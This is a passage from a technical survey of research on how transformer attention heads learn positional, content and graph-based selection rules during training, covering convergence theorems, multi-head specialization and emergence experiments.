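The grandparent has the lower mutual information, as the data processing inequality requires. But the gradient depends on gᵢⱼ, which equals the mutual information only for the parent. For the other positions, gᵢⱼ also depends on how π varies between sequences. The last two columns of the table give gᵢⱼ for two priors. Under the first, the flip probability is always 0.1. Under the second, it is 0.1 in half the sequences and 0.9 in the other half.

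| Position attended to | Mutual information | gᵢⱼ, flip probability always 0.1 | gᵢⱼ, flip probability 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With a constant flip probability, the largest value belongs to the position itself, so the first layer would learn to make each position attend to itself and would fail to recover the graph. This works for that easier task because tokens usually repeat, so the second layer can attend to earlier copies of the last token. On a long sequence, a logit gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 would put 90% of the weight on those copies, which gives exactly the right prediction.

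When the flip probability varies, the model must compare positions with their parents to tell whether tokens tend to repeat, and the value for self-attention falls to zero. Nichani and colleagues exclude the shortcut by assuming that every transition probability averages 1/S over the prior, which is true of the second prior but not the first. Whether the first layer recovers the graph therefore depends on both the graph and the variety of the training sequences.

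### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues uses one constant, γ > 0, in several of its conditions:

- In the graph, every position has at most one parent, which comes earlier in the sequence, and at least a fraction γ of positions have one.
- With probability 1, the prior produces a π whose entries all exceed γ/S. The squared distances between the rows of π and μ must also add up to at least γ²/S, so that the parent's token makes a difference.
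- Relabelling the tokens does not change the prior, and every transition probability averages 1/S.
- A starts at zero and B at β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is at most of order T_eff^(−3/2). T_eff is the effective sequence length defined below.
- Gradient descent trains A while B is frozen, and then B while A is frozen.
- The loss is the exact expected cross-entropy over all possible sequences, with a small constant added to each predicted probability to keep the loss finite.
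- T_eff is at least some polynomial in 1/γ and S.

The effective length, T_eff, is roughly the number of independent samples of π in a sequence. The graph consists of one or more separate trees, and T_eff is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree. For the chain and for input–output pairs, T_eff = T. If position 1 were the parent of all the others except the last, T_eff would be about 1 and the theorem would not apply. Such a sequence shows only what follows a single token, so no model could estimate the rest of π from it.

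Under these conditions, there are learning rates and training times for which every position with a parent puts at least 1 − O(1/T) of its attention weight on that parent. The loss exceeds its minimum by at most O(log T / T_eff^(cγ)), where c is a positive constant.

The guarantee for the second layer is much weaker than for the first. During the second stage, the logit of a matching position rises above the others, and the proof tracks the gap until it is of order log T_eff. Ignoring constant factors, a matching position then has T_eff^(1/12)/(log T)^(1/6) times the weight of a non-matching one. For a chain of a million tokens, this factor is only about 2. The second layer is guaranteed to become sharply selective only as the sequence length goes to infinity.

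The bound on the loss shrinks just as slowly. In the proof, it is proportional to (log² T/T_eff)^(γ/24), and γ must be below 0.2 for the binary chain. This expression drops to one half only when the chain has about 10⁴⁰ tokens. The theorem explains why training finds the graph, but it gives almost no information about accuracy at realistic lengths.

Requiring every transition to have positive probability excludes deterministic functions, even though Nichani and colleagues use such functions to motivate the graph of input–output pairs. Their main example of a suitable prior draws each row of π independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities. For a suitable γ, this prior meets the bounds with probability 0.99.

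The trained model also works for transition matrices unlike those in the training data. Theorem 2 shows that for any π whose entries all exceed γ/S, the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones on at least 99% of sequences. The error bound is of the same order as the bound on the loss. This supports the view that the two layers estimate π from the sequence instead of relying on typical values from the prior.

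Nichani and colleagues also sketch a version for finite training data. The first stage needs on the order of T_eff log T sequences. A finite sample breaks the symmetry between tokens that the analysis of B relies on, so the sketch replaces the second stage with one large gradient step on fresh data.

### Training all the parameters

Nichani and colleagues tested whether the two blocks emerge without the restrictions. They trained every parameter of a disentangled transformer at once, with S = 10, T = 20 and one head per layer, starting from zero weights and running 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) steps of gradient descent. They tried a chain, the graph of input–output pairs and a random graph. Each time, the first layer's position block approached the adjacency matrix, the blocks that compare and return tokens approached multiples of the identity, and the other entries stayed small. The transition probabilities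 came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which makes many of them almost zero, so the behaviour also appears when many probabilities are far below the lower bound the theorem assumes.

They also measured recovery on 20 random graphs, with T = 20 and S = 3. On average, positions with a parent put 0.837 of their first-layer attention weight on it, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between graphs. This is clear evidence that training finds the parents, although about a sixth of the weight still goes elsewhere.

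A more standard transformer, with fixed random embeddings of length 30 and a small feed-forward network between its attention layers, showed a similar pattern in its first-layer attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences. On the random graph, however, positions without a parent, where the head has nothing to retrieve, seemed to attend to the first token, whereas the theorem predicts nearly even attention. This difference resembles an attention sink.

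### Several parents

If each token depends on k earlier tokens, called its parents, a single head that attends to one position cannot deliver all the information. Nichani and colleagues construct a solution with k heads in the first layer, each copying a different parent. At the last position, the first layer copies the parents of the token to be predicted. The second layer then counts how many parents match at each position, so positions where all k match get the highest logits. When each token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it, as in an n-gram model, this construction estimates that model's probabilities.

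They prove that this construction works, but not that training finds it. In three experiments, two with k = 2 and one with k = 3, each trained head attended to a different parent. The weights had to start at small random values, because heads that start identical receive identical gradients and stay identical. A proof that training finds the construction would have to show how small initial differences lead the heads to different parents.

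*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) also concerns what a transformer can represent. It proves that two layers can represent induction heads for Markov chains of any order, where the order is the number of preceding tokens that the next token depends on.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) analyses training on n-gram data. Its two-layer model, which has several heads, relative positional embeddings, a feed-forward network and normalisation, learns a generalised induction head. Each token's parents, the earlier tokens it depends on, are always at fixed distances from it, so the result does not cover arbitrary graphs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* that the feed-forward network in the 2024 model, rather than attention, learns the dependence structure.

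Cheng and colleagues prove that one attention layer with K heads can recover arbitrary graphs with K parents per position. They first show that recovery can fail if every head maximises ordinary mutual information, because all the heads then have the same objective. In an experiment with ten positions and two heads, both heads attended to the same parent.

Their solution is to give each head its own objective. With the parents of a position numbered from left to right, head ℓ maximises a modified mutual information that weights each pair of tokens by how likely the pair would be if the attended position were the ℓ-th parent. In one version of this measure, the true ℓ-th parent has the highest value. Starting from zero, gradient ascent drives head ℓ's attention weight on that parent above 1 − ε, for any chosen ε, in a number of steps polynomial in the sequence length, K and 1/ε. The theorem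 assumes that different parents have different statistical relations to the child, and that the modified information values are estimated with errors below a quarter of the gap between the best position and the runner-up.

This approach handles several heads by changing the training task. The heads are trained to maximise a weighted average of numbers estimated beforehand, rather than to predict tokens. These numbers are much like the fixed token scores in the max-margin models. The objective also assigns a parent to each head. The theorem therefore does not explain why heads trained on next-token prediction would attend to different parents.

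### Which layer has to learn first

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) had already analysed how an induction head forms. Most tokens in its task, as *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains, follow fixed bigram probabilities, which depend only on the previous token. But each sequence also contains trigger tokens, each always followed by the same output token, as "Avada" is by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter. A model can predict the output token by looking up what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

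Bietti and colleagues treated the weight matrices as associative memories, which store links between pairs of vectors, and measured when each matrix had stored the links an induction head needs. By freezing some layers for the first 300 steps, they found that the network learns from the top down. Links in the later parts form first and then allow the key-query matrices to focus attention on the relevant tokens. Their theoretical analysis suggests that a few gradient steps in this order may be enough to learn these links in high dimensions and with plenty of data.

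Nichani and colleagues call this analysis heuristic because it shows only approximately that an induction head forms, and only for a modified architecture. It also requires a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length, while their theorem requires the opposite. In separate work that appeared at about the same time, Edelman and colleagues analyze two steps of gradient descent on a simplified linear transformer, for chains with two possible tokens.

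In both accounts, the first layer can learn only after the later parts of the network use what it copies, even though Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first. Their model starts with the correct output matrix and a second layer that already gives matching tokens slightly more attention. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of this preference, β₀. The gradient would vanish if β₀ were zero, and it would push attention away from the parents if β₀ were negative.

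*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar order for natural text, with all layers trained together. Its attention-only transformer has relative position encodings and starts from small random weights. Let x be the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. When both x and the learning rate are small enough, the output matrix grows in proportion to x, the value matrices to about x²/2 and the key-query matrices to about x⁴/8. Statistics of the text, such as how often one word directly follows another, determine the direction in which each matrix grows. The position encodings grow at the same rate as the key-query matrices.

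The theorem covers only the beginning of training. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, x can be at most about 0.02, so the factor x⁴/8 is below 0.00000002 and attention is still practically uniform. The formulas are the same for every layer at this stage, whereas an induction head needs two layers that do different things. Im and colleagues found in experiments that the trained weights still resembled the formulas after this stage, but they did not prove that any head converges to a selection rule.

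In Nichani and colleagues' data the graph is fixed, but in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) the model has to infer from each sequence how important the earlier tokens are. The paper gives an explicit three-layer construction that performs one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method, and transformers trained from scratch recovered that construction in experiments. Proofs about training itself now also cover symbolic multi-step reasoning (*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, 2025) and graph search (*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, 2026).

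## Position or content, and which head learns which rule

In most of the models discussed so far, the researchers' design determined whether a head would select by position or by content. When both kinds of rule lower the loss, the amount of training data can determine which one fits best. In a layer with several heads, training also has to divide the rules among the heads, and which head learns which rule depends partly on chance.

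### A task that both rules partly solve

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analyse a head that has to imitate a blend of two attention patterns. Each input consists of two tokens, which are independent Gaussian vectors with d entries. The target at each token is a weighted average of both tokens, with weights

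(1 − ω) × content weights + ω × positional weights,

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. In the main example, the positional weights are always 0.6 on the token itself and 0.4 on the other. The content weights depend on a fixed hidden direction. If h₁ and h₂ are the suitably scaled components of the two tokens along this direction, the logit between tokens i and j is hᵢhⱼ.

Suppose h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. Token 1 has a logit of 1 for itself and 2 for token 2, so its content weights are 0.27 and 0.73. With ω = 0.3, its target weights are 0.37 and 0.63.

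The head being trained has one trainable vector q, used as both query and key. It also receives position encodings, p for the first token and −p for the second. If q points along the hidden direction, the head reproduces the content weights. If q points along p, the encodings add a to the first token's component along q and subtract a from the second's. Apart from noise from the tokens' content, each token then has a logit of a² for itself and −a² for the other. With a = 0.45, the two logits differ by 0.405, which gives the weights 0.6 and 0.4. Neither choice of q reproduces the blend.

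### The best rule depends on the amount of data

Cui and colleagues calculate the training loss of both solutions in the limit where d and the number of training inputs, n, go to infinity with a fixed ratio n/d. For a sizeable range of ω, they find that the best solution switches abruptly at a threshold value of this ratio, and they call the switch a phase transition. Below the threshold, the best solution aligns q with the position encodings and not at all with the hidden direction, and above it the reverse is true.

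The threshold has no simple formula and has to be computed by solving a set of equations numerically. It rises with ω because a larger ω makes the content pattern fainter, so detecting it takes more data. For ω = 0.3 the threshold is below 2, so in the simulations with d = 1,000, fewer than 2,000 inputs were enough to make the content rule the better one. Position wins with little data, probably because the model is given the position encodings but has to estimate all d entries of the hidden direction.

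Even where the positional solution is the best available to the head, it is not a good one. In the example with ω = 0.3, a layer that applies one fixed matrix of weights to every input had a lower test error until n/d passed a second threshold, which was always at least as high as the first.

These results have three limitations. The derivation assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues believe but do not prove. They also found no better solution than these two but did not rule one out. The main limitation is that the analysis identifies the solution with the lowest training loss, which training may not reach. In simulations, they reached the content solution by starting gradient descent at the hidden direction, which a real learner would not know. From random starts, gradient descent could end at either solution or get stuck elsewhere.

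More data may not favour one rule over another if both work perfectly. Cui and colleagues show this with a counting task, in which a one-layer transformer must report how often each letter of a 15-letter sequence occurs. In one solution, identical letters attend to each other. In the other, every position puts roughly 40% of its attention on itself and spreads the rest evenly, and the feed-forward network computes the count from this average. Both solutions were more than 99.8% accurate. They obtained each one by holding some weights at zero. When they then released those weights, added a little noise and trained for another 100 epochs, each model kept its attention pattern.

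### Positional and content heads during training

Urrutia and colleagues also use a letter task, which has the same chain of jumps as their jumping task (which they call the number task) but requires a content rule instead of a positional one. Each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter is the first letter of the pair to visit next. For each task, they trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences of 17 tokens that require one to four jumps.

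Two scores, based on the definitions of positional and symbolic (content-based) behaviour, track the heads during training. Both are computed by swapping two tokens and comparing the attention weights at the two places before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The positional score compares the weights in their original order, so if they are 0.9 and 0.1 both before and after the swap, it is 1. The content score compares the new weights with the old ones in exchanged order, which gives only 0.22 in this example. The final scores are averages over many swaps, in which swaps between places with very different weights count more.

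A head with uniform attention scores 1 on both measures. In their earlier paper, Urrutia and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result that only such a head can behave both ways at once. The variance of a head's logits is at most the mean squared change in the logit at each position when the tokens are permuted, plus the mean squared change in each token's logit when it moves. If both changes are small, the logits are therefore nearly equal.

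At the start of training, attention was close to uniform and both scores were high. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. The number task produced both positional and content heads, while the letter task produced only content heads. In the number task, positional heads carried out the jumps, and content heads passed the answer up through the remaining layers. Positional heads could have passed on the answer just as well, so the task does not explain why content heads learned to do this.

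The order in which heads became pure also fits the learning curves. The number model first solved inputs with one jump, then those with two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. The letter model learned all four kinds of input at almost the same time, once the head in layer 11 was pure, because every input depends on that head. This timing supports the proposed mechanism, but the training curves alone do not show that purity causes the gain in accuracy.

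### Why positional heads fail on longer inputs

The transformers in these experiments use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The angle between a query and a key then depends on their distance. RoPE uses many rotation speeds. In the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 model families, Urrutia and colleagues found that content heads mostly use slow rotations, which barely change with distance, and positional heads use faster ones.

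In their later paper, they construct a positional head with a single rotation angle θ. All keys are the same vector, and the query for "jump back σ places" is that vector rotated by −σθ. From position n, the logit at position j is then

cos((n − j − σ)θ),

which is largest at the target, j = n − σ. The weakness of this head is that the cosine repeats. With θ = 0.8, a value they take from the trained number model, eight steps make 6.4 radians, only slightly more than a full turn of 6.28. The position eight places from the target therefore has a logit of 0.993, compared with 1 at the target. On longer inputs, the position 55 places away comes within 0.0002 of the target.

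No choice of angle avoids this problem. Among the first n + 1 multiples of any θ, two must lie within 2π/n of each other on the circle, so the discrepancy, which is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up, is at most 2π²/n². For a content head, the corresponding bound is 1 − cos(2π/k − nθ), where k is the number of letters. If the head does not rotate its queries and keys, θ is 0 and the bound for eight letters is 0.29 at any length.

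Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the inputs by adding tokens before the part that contains the answer. The letter model was still more than 90% accurate at 850 tokens, about fifty times the training length, while the number model hardly generalised. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory, but the size does not. With the angle of 0.0027 that they use for the letter model, the bound for a content head reaches zero at about 290 tokens. The trained model must therefore distinguish letters in some way that the one-angle construction does not capture.

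They also gave single-jump versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, without extended reasoning. On sequences of 100 tokens, all three models were right less than 10% of the time on the number task and more than 65% of the time on the letter task. The experiment did not examine attention heads, so the models may have failed at counting for other reasons.

### Heads that start alike

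The question of which head learns which rule arises only when a layer has more than one head. When several heads train on the same loss, something has to make them learn different rules. Cheng and colleagues did this in their theorem by giving each head its own objective. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) shows how heads can learn different rules without separate objectives.

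In the task, each token depends on the previous w tokens, which are split into groups. The model has to average the tokens in each group, multiply each average by that group's own matrix and add the results to get the logits of the next token. Groups with larger matrices matter more. In the main experiment, w is 12 and the model has three heads. The 12 positions are split into three groups of four neighbours, and the most recent group matters most.

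The heads did not divide the work at first:

| Training step | What the heads attended to |
|---|---|
| 0 | All three: evenly to all positions |
| 60 | All three: mainly the most important group |
| 300 | Two: the most important group; one: the second group |
| 1,000 | Each head: a different group |

Yüksel and colleagues call the early stage competitive and the later one cooperative. As the model's attention changed, its predictions first approached those of a transformer limited to the last 4 tokens, then those of one limited to the last 8, and finally the last 12.

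The number of stages depended on how much the groups differed in importance. When all groups mattered equally, the transformer learned one pattern first, determined by chance, and then learned the other two together. The amount of data also mattered, as it did in Cui and colleagues' model. With only 600 training samples, the transformer learned the first two patterns and gave little weight to the third group.

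### Why all heads first choose the same position

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analyse a regression problem in which each group is a single position. Head k has a logit for each position, which gives attention weights sₖᵢ, and a value matrix Vₖ. The target applies a fixed matrix Aᵢ to the token at position i and adds up the results. If the tokens are uncorrelated and have the identity matrix as their covariance, the expected loss is, apart from a constant for noise,

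½ Σᵢ ‖Rᵢ‖², where Rᵢ = Aᵢ − Σₖ sₖᵢVₖ.

Rᵢ is the part of position i's matrix that the heads together have not yet learned. Under gradient flow, the logit of position i in head k changes at the rate

sₖᵢ (⟨Vₖ, Rᵢ⟩ − the head's weighted average of ⟨Vₖ, Rⱼ⟩ over all positions j),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the feedback of the value-softmax model, with ⟨Vₖ, Rᵢ⟩ as the usefulness of a position. The difference is that all heads share the same Rᵢ.

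If attention starts uniform and the value matrices start at zero, every Vₖ first grows towards the average of the target matrices. Yüksel and colleagues assume that these matrices are orthogonal and have different sizes. The average is most useful at the position with the largest matrix, so all heads shift their attention to that position. If the three matrices have sizes 4, 2 and 1, the loss starts at ½(16 + 4 + 1) = 10.5. It falls to 2.5 once the heads have learned the first matrix, to 0.5 after the second, and to zero after the third.

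Theorem 1 proves that identical heads converge to the most important position, provided they do not initially favour another. Each of the h heads ends up supplying 1/h of that position's matrix. Real heads start with small differences. Theorem 2 shows that if these are at most ε, they grow at most exponentially and stay below √ε for a time proportional to log(1/ε). When Yüksel and colleagues started the heads exactly alike, the transformer learned only one pattern.

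When one head moves its weight away from a position, the remaining heads compensate. Suppose one of three heads still has 0.8 of its weight on position 1 but has begun to add to its value matrix a matrix B that it needs for position 2. The layer's output now contains an unwanted 0.8B applied to the token at position 1. The other two heads can cancel this term if each adds −0.4B to its own value matrix. Yüksel and colleagues found such negative components in the trained transformer too. These components fade as the first head moves its weight away from position 1.

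The theory proves only part of the sequence of stages. Theorem 4 shows that the departing head converges to the second position, but only in an approximation where the other heads adjust much faster. The theorem also assumes that this head already leans slightly towards the second position and never returns to the first.

### When softmax leaves the heads mixed

Heads can also divide a task without any of them learning one simple rule. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extends single-location regression to several heads. The signal in the relevant token is a sum of F fixed hidden directions, with random coefficients that change from input to input. Each head has one trainable vector, and the layer has to output the relevant token by averaging its heads' outputs.

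The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent with fresh inputs at every step, as the token dimension D goes to infinity. If the signal has a nonzero average, all heads first align with it, after a number of inputs proportional to D. The heads separate later, after a number of inputs proportional to D log D, because their small random differences take time to grow. In a simulation with D = 10,000, alignment with the average began at about time 1 and the heads separated at about time 10.

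After that, the heads learn the remaining directions in order of how much the signal varies along them. With standard softmax, however, each head learns a mixture. For two directions and four heads, the result is:

| Head | Component along direction 1 | Component along direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + |
| 2 | + | − |
| 3 | − | + |
| 4 | − | − |

The heads first split evenly between the two signs of direction 1. When they learn direction 2, the new split tends to be orthogonal to the old one, so each half splits again. Sagitova and colleagues prove only the start of this process and support the later stages with heuristic arguments and numerical solutions.

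Standard softmax has a further disadvantage when the signal is strong and can have either sign along one direction, with one head for each sign. On every input, one head selects the relevant token, but the other head's weights must also sum to 1, so it puts them on noise. Averaging the two heads gives the relevant token a weight of only ½. Sagitova and colleagues prove that standard softmax cannot reach zero error on such data, however strong the signal. A trainable factor for each head does not help, because the factor cannot change from input to input.

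They compare two other normalisations. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head with low logits can output almost nothing. This is equivalent to adding a token with a fixed logit and a value of zero, like the near-zero attention sinks described above. With softmax-1, the error vanishes for strong signals, but the heads still learn mixtures of directions. Bayes-softmax divides the exponentials of all heads by a shared total, so a head with high logits suppresses the others. Each head then tends to align with a single direction. If the signal has a finite number of possible values, one head per value is enough to match the best possible predictor.

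A test with handwritten digits as the signal gave similar results. The vectors learned with standard softmax blended several digits, whereas the vectors learned with Bayes-softmax showed distinct digits. Whether one can read a rule from a single head therefore depends partly on how the layer normalises its weights.

### Chance in when a pattern appears

In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, the time at which heads separate varies between runs. They conjecture that this variation becomes negligible relative to the time itself as D grows. In real language models, the variation can be large. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410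 million parameters.

In one test, models had to complete a repeated string. Models of the same size learned to do this at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average. In the runs examined closely, the probability of the right answer jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, and some heads changed from nearly uniform attention to readable patterns such as "attend to the previous token".

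To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied only attention weights from the checkpoint after the jump into the model just before it. Copying them for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, and copying them for fewer heads recovered less. This is causal evidence, though they chose the heads by their effect on the same input and left out those that were turning into attention sinks.

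They then trained one-layer transformers with eight heads on a task where the relevant positions are known. Each sequence has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, and each output bit is the parity of a fixed set of three input bits. The loss fell in sudden steps as the model learned one output bit after another, and the order and timing differed between seeds. No output bit matters more than another, so the task resembles Yüksel and colleagues' task with equally important groups, where chance also determined what came first.

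The model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps with eight input bits per output instead of three. When Baherwani and colleagues added a constant to every head's logits at the correct positions, training finished in under 1,000 steps. The same intervention worked on a task where each of 512 cells depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. The main difficulty was therefore finding the positions, since the model learned the rest of the computation easily. As a training method, the intervention requires already knowing the pattern that training is supposed to find.

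More heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns separately, so more heads are more likely to find the right pattern. At a fixed total width, even 128 heads of dimension 1 quickly learned the parity task.

### A rule that no single head follows

In one of the sudden steps on the parity task, two heads sharpened at the same time and together covered the three input bits needed for one output bit. The layer had recovered the rule for that output bit, but neither head's pattern showed the whole rule.

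In Yüksel and colleagues' regression problem, the loss depends only on the sum Σₖ sₖᵢVₖ at each position, so exchanging two heads doesn't change it. Three heads can learn three rules, one each, in 6 ways, and twelve heads can learn twelve rules in about 479 million ways, all with the same loss. The random initialization determines which assignment training reaches.

Heads can also mix the rules instead of taking one each. Suppose a layer has to compute Ax₁ + Bx₂. One head can attend to x₁ with value matrix A and another to x₂ with B. The layer gives the same output if one head averages both tokens with value matrix 2B and another attends to x₁ with A − B. In the main experiment, Yüksel and colleagues' transformers consistently converged to one rule per head. When the groups of positions overlapped, several sparse solutions could exist, and the starting weights could influence which one training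 reached.

Checking whether a layer has recovered a rule therefore requires combining the attention weights and value matrices of all its heads. Looking for a single head that follows the rule can fail even within one trained model. In seven runs of the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied, two inputs of the same string-repetition task shared on average only 6 of their 16 most influential heads. That average is above the one or two expected by chance, but in one run the inputs shared only two.

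## The assumptions behind the guarantees and what happens without them

Each convergence proof holds for one kind of task, one way of training and certain starting points. The table compares the main theorems so far.

| Study and task | What training adjusts | Loss and method | Start | Finite time or limit | Resulting attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarzanagh and colleagues: classification with a fixed readout | One query | Decreasing loss, gradient descent | Long query near a locally optimal direction | Limit | One-hot on a locally optimal token in each input |
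| Vasudeva and colleagues: the same, with nearly orthogonal tokens | Key-query matrix | Decreasing loss, normalised gradient descent | Small, in any direction | Limit, with a rate | One-hot on the best token in each input |
| Varre and colleagues: a fixed target and no input | Logits and value vectors | Logistic loss, gradient flow | Equal logits, random values | Limit | One-hot on the position that was most useful at the start |
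| Wang and colleagues: average the positions a query names | Key-query and value matrices | Expected squared error, gradient descent | Zero | Finite number of steps for a given loss | Close to an even split over the named positions |
| Marion and colleagues: single-location regression | Two directions | Expected squared error, gradient descent with rescaling | Vectors that meet three exact orthogonality conditions | Limit | Right direction, with a sharpness set in advance |
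| Zhang and colleagues: imitate a teacher's fixed averaging | Key-query and value matrices | Expected squared error, gradient descent | Zero | Limit, with a rate | The teacher's averaging weights |
| Nichani and colleagues: hidden graph | One block in each of two layers, one after the other | Expected cross-entropy, gradient descent | First block zero, second a small multiple of the identity | Finite number of steps | First layer nearly one-hot on each position's parent |
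| Yüksel and colleagues: several positions of unequal importance | Logits and value matrices of several heads | Expected squared error, gradient flow | Identical heads | Limit | All heads one-hot on the most important position |

The last five theorems use the exact average loss over all possible inputs instead of a finite dataset. None of the eight covers Adam or weight decay. Attention to a few positions can solve every task in the table, but not every task in general.

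### Tasks that need an average

Zhang and Cao (2026) observe in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* that existing proofs about softmax training mostly concern tasks that attention can solve perfectly by "sparse selection". These proofs usually show that some logits go to infinity faster than the others. In Zhang and Cao's own task, the best logits are finite.

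The input contains n examples. Each has a vector xᵢ of d Gaussian numbers and a label yᵢ of 1 or −1, which comes from a hidden linear classifier. The input also contains a first guess θ at that classifier, and the layer has to improve the guess. If zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, the guess is right about example i when θ · zᵢ is positive. The exponential loss of θ is the average of exp(−θ · zᵢ), and its negative gradient divided by the loss itself is

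Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ) zᵢ / Σⱼ exp(−θ · zⱼ).

This is exactly the output of a softmax head with logits −θ · zᵢ and value vectors zᵢ. Adding a multiple of it to θ is one step of normalised gradient descent. The head gives the most weight to the examples that θ fits worst, but every example contributes.

Zhang and Cao prove that training from zero initialisation finds this head when the target is one step of ordinary, unnormalised gradient descent. Symmetry again reduces the trained matrices to two numbers, the strengths of the key-query and value matrices. Both converge exponentially fast to finite values, and the key-query strength ends up close to 1. The loss does not reach zero, because a softmax head always normalises and so cannot exactly match the unnormalised target.

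If the features have variance 1 and d is large, the logits have a standard deviation of about 1. An example with a logit of 2 then gets about 4.5 times an equal share of the attention, or 0.0045 of the total if there are 1,000 examples. One sentence can still describe the pattern ("weight each example by how badly the current guess fits it"), but it has to give proportions rather than list positions.

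In-context linear regression shows why sharper attention can be worse. The model now predicts the answer for a new vector from L examples with noisy numerical answers. Suppose the key-query matrix is ω times the identity. A larger ω gives more weight to examples that resemble the new vector, so the useful part of the head's output grows in proportion to ω. But it also concentrates the weight on fewer examples, so the noise grows like exp(dω²/2). The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to ω exp(−dω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/√d. At that value the logits again have a standard deviation of about 1, and a weighted average of 100 examples is roughly as noisy as a plain average of 37.

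In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient flow reaches this finite value. Their model trains keys, queries and values separately and divides several regression tasks among several heads. The head with the largest initial output weight for a task ends up handling it. The theorem requires the initial matrices to be small and already aligned with the hidden directions that separate the tasks. These directions would not be known in practice, although Chen and colleagues show that weights of this form are close to optimal.

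Attention can even end up uniform. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on transitive inference. The symbols form separate chains, such as A → B → C, and the model has to decide whether the first of two symbols leads to the second. In the negative examples, the two symbols come from different chains. In one version the input is just the pair, while in the other the pair is followed by the remaining symbols of the second symbol's chain. On 1,000 inputs, the trained attention weights were almost identical to an even split in the longer version and fairly close to one in the shorter version.

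Tong and colleagues' explanation uses the margin, which favoured one-hot attention in the models of Tarzanagh and colleagues. Here, attending more to one symbol or position would raise the margin on some training examples. But every symbol occurs in every position, equally often under both labels, so the same change would lower the margin on other examples. The dataset's margin is the smallest margin of any example, so concentrating attention could only reduce it. Their measurements support this conjecture, but they have not proved it.

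In the longer version of this task, the answer depends on whether the first symbol belongs to the same chain as the rest, but uniform attention gives that symbol a smaller share as the chain gets longer. To keep training accuracy high, the network's width had to grow with the square of the chain length, whereas with pairs alone it had to grow only in proportion to the length.

### Training attention and the output together

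The first two theorems in the table fix the readout, and Nichani and colleagues train their layers one after the other. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show that such separations can decide whether training succeeds. Their model has to say whether a string contains a certain symbol, which it must identify from labelled examples. The alphabet has d symbols and the strings have no maximum length, though long ones are rare. With γᵢ as the total attention weight on all copies of symbol i, and βᵢ as that symbol's output weight, the model computes

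Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ − 1.

The sign of the result is the answer. Ideally, the target symbol has an output weight of 2 and receives all the attention whenever it occurs, and the other symbols have an output weight of 0.

If only the attention logits are trained, then for any fixed output weights there is a target symbol for which no logits bring the loss close to zero. The same is true if only the output weights are trained and the attention logits are fixed. This matters for the max-margin theorems because they describe where attention converges for a given readout, and a readout chosen without knowledge of the task may be unsuitable.

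The order of training matters too. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, if the alphabet has at least nine symbols, taking one gradient step on the attention logits from uniform attention and then training the output fails for some target symbol, however long the output is trained. As in the value-softmax model, a symbol's logit changes according to how far its output weight lies above the weighted average. Equal output weights therefore leave the logits unchanged, and random ones change them according to differences unrelated to the target.

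Training succeeds in three phases: one gradient step on the output weights, one on the attention logits, and then further training of the output weights. The first step gives the target symbol a larger output weight than the others, and the second turns this difference into concentrated attention. The theorem requires a very large step size for the attention logits, more than 20,000 for 50 symbols and a final loss of 0.01.

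When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers at once on 50 symbols, the output weights began to separate first. Attention started to move noticeably at about step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127. They saw the same order at the start of training on five other tasks, although the output weights led only briefly on one of them. This lag is an empirical observation, because the theorem covers only training in separate phases. It suggests a reason for a common theoretical assumption, made for example by Tian and colleagues in 2023, that the output layer learns faster than attention.

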